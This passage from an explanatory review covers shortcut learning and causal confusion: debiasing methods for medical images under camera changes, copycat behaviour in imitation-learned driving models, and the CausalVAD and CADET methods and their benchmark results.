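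Other debiasing methods can also use the groups that CAPRA estimates. This raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons on retinal, skin and chest images. For example, Just Train Twice rose from 60.3% to 73.2% on BRSET. The exception was DFR on CheXpert, which fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, while its balanced accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The comparisons leave out ERM, and all use test images from the same collections as the training images. Li, Li and colleagues report no results for these combinations on mBRSET, which would show whether they help with a new camera.

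### A clearer reversal between two clinic cameras

A study that used no debiasing gives firmer evidence that a new camera can change a ranking. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained classifiers on BRSET photographs from a Canon camera and tested them on those from a Nikon. All the classifiers used features from the same frozen retinal network. One task was to grade retinopathy on a five-level scale. The score measured agreement with the specialists and penalised large errors more heavily (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

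| Classifier | Canon test images | Nikon test images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, chosen on Canon images | 0.692 (0.615–0.765) | 0.527 (0.478–0.577) |
| Support vector machine | 0.662 (0.581–0.739) | 0.716 (0.671–0.760) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. On Canon images, the intervals overlap so much that the two classifiers are practically tied. On Nikon images, the intervals are far apart, and the support vector machine, which placed second on Canon images, did better. At all four image resolutions, the support vector machine scored higher on Nikon images than on Canon images, while the boosted trees scored lower.

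Nikon photographs were more often of inadequate quality than Canon ones (18.6% against 8.8%), and Tang can't separate this from the effect of the camera. But poorer images alone wouldn't explain why one classifier improved. The reversal also depended on the task. For detecting retinopathy, the classifier chosen on Canon images was still the best on Nikon images, with an AUC of 0.940 on Canon and 0.946 on Nikon.

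A test on source data can reveal a failure, as it did for Just Train Twice on the bandage images. But a small lead in such a test doesn't establish which method will do better with another camera or collection, and in the skin studies even a large lead on a trap set didn't. Neither the skin studies nor the handheld test of CAPRA examined whether a label-free method would keep an advantage over ERM when the camera changes. On outside images, the only debiasing methods the skin studies compared with ERM were supervised, and the handheld test didn't include ERM.

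## Driving models that learn the wrong cue

Many driving models learn by imitation. Engineers record what an expert driver sees and does, then train a network to predict the expert's actions from the recorded images. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate how this can go wrong with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the images include the dashboard, the network can predict braking in the recordings from the light alone. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking.

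This is *causal confusion*, in which the model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action (here, an effect of it) instead of the action's cause. A lake background becomes misleading when the birds or the photographers change, but the brake light misleads even on the same road in the same weather, because the model is now driving in place of the expert whose braking switched on the light.

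### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues trained networks on simple control tasks and Atari games, with and without information about the expert's previous action. In the games, they printed that action on the screen as a number. In Pong, adding the number lowered the network's prediction error on held-out expert play but also lowered its score when it played the game.

They reproduce a similar result that Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for networks driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

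| Input | Perplexity on held-out recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead images and the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Overhead images only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The first column of results comes from an *open-loop* test, which compares the model's predictions with recordings of the expert's driving, so the predictions don't affect what the model sees next. The other columns come from a *closed-loop* test, in which the model's actions do affect what it sees next. The network that received the car's past positions did better in the open-loop test but had nearly twice as many collisions in the closed-loop test.

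To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can run with any subset of its input features switched off:

$$\pi_G(X)=f\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

$X$ is the list of features, and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps or removes each feature. The network then acts in the environment with different settings of $G$, and the method favours the settings that earn the most reward. Pong's 30 features allow over a billion settings, so the method estimates each feature's contribution separately instead of trying every setting. On the two simplest tasks, it found the correct causes within tens of attempts.

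This needs no bias labels, but the model has to act to get information that recordings alone can't provide. A version for cars would have to let confused models drive, which is feasible in a simulator but dangerous on a road. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose a method that needs only the ability to choose the starting state, but they too tested it on simple control tasks.

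### The copycat problem

The most common form of causal confusion in driving is probably the *copycat problem*, in which a model repeats its previous action. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert's action stays the same until the light turns green. A network that always repeats the last action makes only one mistake in the recording, but when it controls the car, the car never leaves the light.

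Hiding the previous action doesn't solve the problem, because a network can infer it from earlier images. Removing those images also removes useful information, such as how fast another car is approaching.

Wen and colleagues argue that training favours the copycat when

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\theta^{R*})>\epsilon_{CP}$$

The left side is the best-driving policy's average squared error on the recordings. The right side is the share of frames where the expert's action changes unexpectedly. The paper assumes that the copycat has an error of 1 on these frames and 0 on all others, and acknowledges that the argument isn't fully rigorous.

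Suppose 1% of frames contain such a change, so the copycat's average error is 0.01. A good driver that differs slightly from the expert in every frame might have an average error of 0.02, so training would select the copycat. If each rare frame counts five times, the copycat's weighted average error rises to 0.048, while the good driver's stays at 0.02.

Their method puts this into practice:

1. Train a small network $\psi$ to predict the expert's action $a_t$ from earlier actions alone, without any images.
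2. Measure its error on each frame, $\mathrm{APE}_t=(\psi(a_{t-1},a_{t-2},\dots)-a_t)^2$.
3. Give the frames with the largest errors a high weight $w_t$ and all other frames a weight of 1. A second version varies the weights smoothly.
4. Train the driving network $\pi$ on image sequences $\tilde o_t$ to minimise $\sum_t w_t\,(\pi(\tilde o_t)-a_t)^2$.

The small network serves the same purpose as the first model in Just Train Twice, but it can learn only from past actions. That first model is trained on the whole image, so it may also learn the intended feature.

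The recordings already contain the past actions, so nobody has to label the frames, but the designer must name past actions as the suspected cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) states that its method is simpler than that of de Haan and colleagues because the cue is known. Neither method would reveal that a model brakes for a particular building.

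### Results in the CARLA simulator

Wen and colleagues trained driving networks on 100 hours of recordings from CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and tested them on 100 episodes in dense traffic. The table gives the percentage of episodes completed successfully, with standard deviations. The networks in the last column didn't receive the car's speed.

| Training | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
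| Single image | 42.7 ± 8.7 | 9.2 ± 2.4 |
| Image history | 33.0 ± 4.2 | 25.7 ± 1.0 |
| History, information about the last action removed | 35.7 ± 3.6 | 27.4 ± 4.1 |
| History, with 120,000 expert queries | 35.2 ± 3.1 | 28.3 ± 3.5 |
| History, keyframes upweighted | 43.4 ± 0.8 | 36.8 ± 5.8 |
| History, AdaBoost | 3.0 ± 1.4 | 10.0 ± 2.2 |

When the networks received the car's speed, keyframe weighting only raised the history network's performance to that of a network that sees one image. Wen and colleagues suggest that, in this benchmark, speed is most of what a driver needs to know about the past. When they withheld the speed, earlier images became valuable. Keyframe weighting then raised the success rate by 11 points over ordinary training on image histories, but the network still failed in most episodes.

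AdaBoost resembles Just Train Twice more closely. It trains history networks one after another and gives more weight to frames on which they make large errors. Its poor result doesn't settle whether the designer must name the cue. On the drive that Wen and colleagues plotted, the ordinary history network made its largest errors on much the same frames as the copycat. AdaBoost may have failed because its weights grow over several rounds. Wen and colleagues found that too much weight on keyframes could leave a network unable to stay in its lane.

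As in Just Train Twice, wrong labels could get high weights. Wen and colleagues raise this possibility but hadn't encountered it in their experiments.

Keyframe weighting also does not eliminate copying. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) tested for copying directly and found that an ordinary history network ignored the scene and repeated its previous action in nearly half of cases. Keyframe weighting lowered this share somewhat, and the paper's own method lowered it to 16.2%.

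### Why scores on recorded drives mislead

In the CARLA experiments with speed as an input, the keyframe network drove better than the ordinary history network but had a slightly higher average error on held-out recordings. Its error was lower on the rare frames where the action changed and slightly higher on the many others. A developer who chose the model with the lowest validation error would therefore have rejected it.

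Wen and colleagues also let each network drive and compared its actions with what the simulator's rule-based expert would have done in the same situations. The average squared error was 0.07 for the keyframe network and 0.11 for the ordinary one. This test reversed the networks' ranking because it used situations that resulted from their own driving.

More recent planners usually predict a path for the next few seconds. The common open-loop score, L2 error, is the average distance between the predicted positions $\hat y_t$ and the recorded ones $y_t$:

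$$\mathrm{L2}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat y_t-y_t\rVert$$

A planner can often do well on this score without using any information about the road. If a car is travelling straight at 10 metres per second, it will probably be 30 metres further on in three seconds. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, show straight driving.

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for auditing trained planners, cites *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and others, 2024) as direct evidence of this problem. According to *CADET*, the earlier paper shows that the car's own state, such as its speed, largely determines the usual nuScenes scores, and that removing the perception input leaves those scores almost unchanged.

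A closed-loop test can expose such a planner because the planner's mistakes affect what it sees next. If it drifts towards the kerb, the kerb is closer in its next image, and it has to recover from a situation that the expert may never have been in. However, closed-loop tests usually take place in simulators, so the images and traffic are artificial. NAVSIM, another common benchmark, is a compromise that uses a simulation in which other road users don't react to the car.

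### CausalVAD: subtracting the driving context

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to remove misleading cues without naming each one. They start from VAD, a planner that turns camera images into a separate list of features for each object, map element and moving road user. If other cars brake mostly at junctions, the planner may learn to slow down at every junction, or may respond too slowly when a car brakes elsewhere.

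The method builds on *backdoor adjustment*, a standard formula from causal inference:

$$P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S=s))=\sum_z P(Y\mid S=s,\,Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

$S$ is the scene feature of interest, $Y$ is the driving decision and $Z$ is the context. Suppose drivers brake 90% of the time when a car ahead brakes at a junction and 60% of the time when one brakes on an open road. If 80% of the scenes with a braking car are at junctions, drivers brake in 84% of those scenes. The formula instead weights the two contexts by how common they are across all scenes. If 20% of all scenes are at junctions, it gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%.

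The contexts in CausalVAD have no names or labels. Tang and colleagues run a trained VAD model over the training data and cluster its features. The averages of the clusters serve as *prototypes* of driving contexts: 10 for objects, 3 for the map and 6 for moving road users. They then train a new planner with these prototypes held fixed. One added module estimates how much the context contributes to the classification of each object or map element and subtracts it. Another cleans the features that the prediction and planning stages use:

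$$S_{\text{clean}}=S_{\text{in}}-G\odot C_{\text{spur}}$$

$C_{\text{spur}}$ is the part of the features $S_{\text{in}}$ that the module reconstructs from the prototypes, and the learned gate $G$ controls how much of it to remove.

The link between this subtraction and the formula is weak. Tang and colleagues write both the adjusted prediction and the output of an ordinary network as a causal part plus the average effect of context. Taken literally, this means the ordinary network needs no correction. Perhaps the average in the ordinary network's output should cover only the contexts that usually accompany the scene, but then the method should also add the overall average back. They describe their method as an approximation and don't claim to prove that it identifies causes.

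The training loss is also the same as VAD's, so the gate learns to remove information when doing so helps the model imitate the recordings. A prototype can contain useful information as well as misleading context. If cars never braked on open roads in the recordings, nobody could use the formula itself to estimate how drivers respond to braking there.

### How CausalVAD performed

The table compares CausalVAD with VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD on which Tang and colleagues based it. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop simulator.

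| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, average L2 error | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| nuScenes, collision rate | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| NAVSIM score | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 14.18% | 19.42% |

CausalVAD reduced the collision rate on nuScenes by 75%, but it still failed on about four routes in five in closed-loop driving. DriveMoE, a planner designed for closed-loop tests, succeeded on 48.64% of routes. Tang and colleagues say that CausalVAD has the lowest L2 error of the methods they compare on nuScenes, but their table lists 0.34 metres for another planner, ORION.

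They also report results for turns, which are rare in nuScenes. VAD-tiny's error was 0.75 metres on straight drives and 1.07 on turns, while CausalVAD's was 0.55 and 0.69. This suggests that CausalVAD relies less on a default of driving straight. However, each model's overall error in the table above is lower than its error on either kind of scene, which can't be right if every scene is one or the other. Tang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

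The researchers gave both planners false speeds to test how much they relied on the car's own state. When the input speed was zero, VAD-tiny's error rose to 6.94 metres and CausalVAD's to 4.80. Each was about nine times the planner's normal error, so CausalVAD was hardly less sensitive in proportion. It was clearly more robust only when the input was an unrealistic 100 metres per second, which produced an error of 6.01 metres for CausalVAD and 18.31 for VAD-tiny. Even a good planner needs the car's speed to predict where the car will be in three seconds, so a large error after a false reading doesn't show that speed is a misleading cue.

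Tang and colleagues report training the model only on nuScenes before testing it in NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Those environments were new to the model, and the closed-loop gain is better evidence of robustness than the nuScenes scores. But they give no results for individual cities, so the paper doesn't show how the planner would do in a city it hadn't seen. They also report no test in a real vehicle.

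### CADET: using physics to judge a cue

Guo and colleagues argue that training statistics can't distinguish a cause from a cue that accompanies it in every environment. The results on the coloured digits also showed this limit.

CADET gets its outside information from physics. It takes a trained planner and removes the features of one detected object at a time to see how far the planned path moves. It then estimates whether that object could physically affect the car:

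$$\rho_i=c_i\,\max(\pi_i,\tau_i)\,\omega_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence in object $i$, $\pi_i$ measures how far the object or its predicted motion overlaps the car's path, $\tau_i$ is higher when a collision is closer in time, and $\omega_i$ is a weight for the type of object. In the single-frame tests, the suspicion score is

$$\mathrm{PCR}_i=\tilde I_i\,(1-\rho_i)$$

where $\tilde I_i$ is the object's influence on the plan, divided by that of the most influential object. A mailbox with an influence of 0.9 and a $\rho$ of 0.05 scores 0.86, well above the threshold of 0.5, so CADET flags it. A car directly ahead might have an influence of 1 and a $\rho$ of 0.8. CADET never flags an object whose $\rho$ is 0.6 or more, so it leaves that car alone. It can then remove the flagged objects' features and plan again, without retraining.

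Guo and colleagues tested this on 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner they had programmed to brake for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards only in sunshine. The table shows how well four rules detected these dependencies.

| Rule for flagging an object | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| High influence on the plan | 34% | 92% |
| Physically irrelevant | 19% | 91% |
| Influence varies with the environment | 11% | 20% |
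| CADET | 95% | 89% |

The third rule missed the mailboxes because the planner braked for them in every environment. It also wrongly flagged real hazards, because the planner was appropriately more cautious around pedestrians at night. CADET did much better, but the test favored it because nearly all the misleading objects were outside the car's path.

If a child stands still beside the road, outside the car's path, then $\pi_i$ and $\tau_i$ can both be zero, which makes the whole product zero however much weight the method gives to pedestrians. A careful driver would slow down, but CADET could treat it as a mistake if the planner did the same. Physics provides outside information, but somebody still has to decide which physical relationships matter. The audit also covers only detected objects, so it wouldn't catch a planner that copies its own previous action.

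Guo and colleagues audited SparseDrive, an existing planner, on 81 frames of real recordings from nuScenes. Physically relevant objects had on average 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as irrelevant ones. The most influential irrelevant object in each frame moved the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical relevant object (0.046). They interpret this as a sign that the planner occasionally relies heavily on the wrong objects. But they are comparing a maximum with an average. Each frame has about 50 objects, most of them irrelevant, so the maximum will be fairly high even if the planner is only slightly sensitive to each.

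Removing the flagged objects raised L2 error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues take the small change as evidence that open-loop scores don't measure reliance on misleading cues. It could also mean that the removal made the plans slightly worse. Their own stability score rose from 0.887 to 0.896, but on real frames they choose the test objects for this score with the same physics rule that the correction uses, so they call the result an upper bound on the true effect. They leave closed-loop testing, which could settle the question, to future work.

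### Explanations in words

Some newer driving models are vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. Developers hope that making such a model explain its decision will help it find the real cause of a danger. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested this with five open models on videos of accidents. Each model was trained to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping its speed, both with and without first writing a counterfactual explanation, for example that the accident wouldn't have happened if a certain car had been absent.

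The researchers then hid different parts of the videos. People changed their decisions most often when the object that caused the accident was hidden, but most of the models showed no such pattern. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave these results before any reinforcement learning.

| Hidden part of the video | Decisions changed, without explanations | Decisions changed, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
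| Object that caused the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| Irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

The models' decisions changed about half the time even when only background was removed, so the models seem generally unstable as well as insensitive to the cause. Training with explanations made this model more cautious. On normal videos without accidents, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% when trained without explanations.

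Oh and Lee call this a linguistic shortcut, although they didn't find the words responsible. When they inserted text into the normal videos, the model trained with explanations chose to stop or slow down more often after harmless text than after warnings of danger.

Their results give another reason to distrust scores on recorded drives. On drives where the human moved at least half a metre sideways, a model trained without counterfactual explanations predicted a movement of that size 18.9% of the time, compared with only 5.6% for one trained with them. Most drives in nuScenes are straight, so a model that avoids turning can still get a low average error. Oh and Lee suggest this may explain some of the gains that earlier work attributed to better reasoning.

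### Evidence from real roads

None of these studies reports a real-car test of its method or data from a deployed fleet. The strongest evidence comes from closed-loop simulators, where keyframe weighting and CausalVAD both improved on their baselines but still failed on most routes.

A road test of debiasing would need a great deal of driving because serious failures are rare. Suppose an ordinary planner fails once every 100,000 kilometres and a debiased planner fails half as often. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each would have to drive about 4.7 million kilometres on comparable roads. Testing for one suspected cue, for example by checking whether a stationary car moves off when the light turns green, would need far less driving, but someone would have to suspect that cue first.
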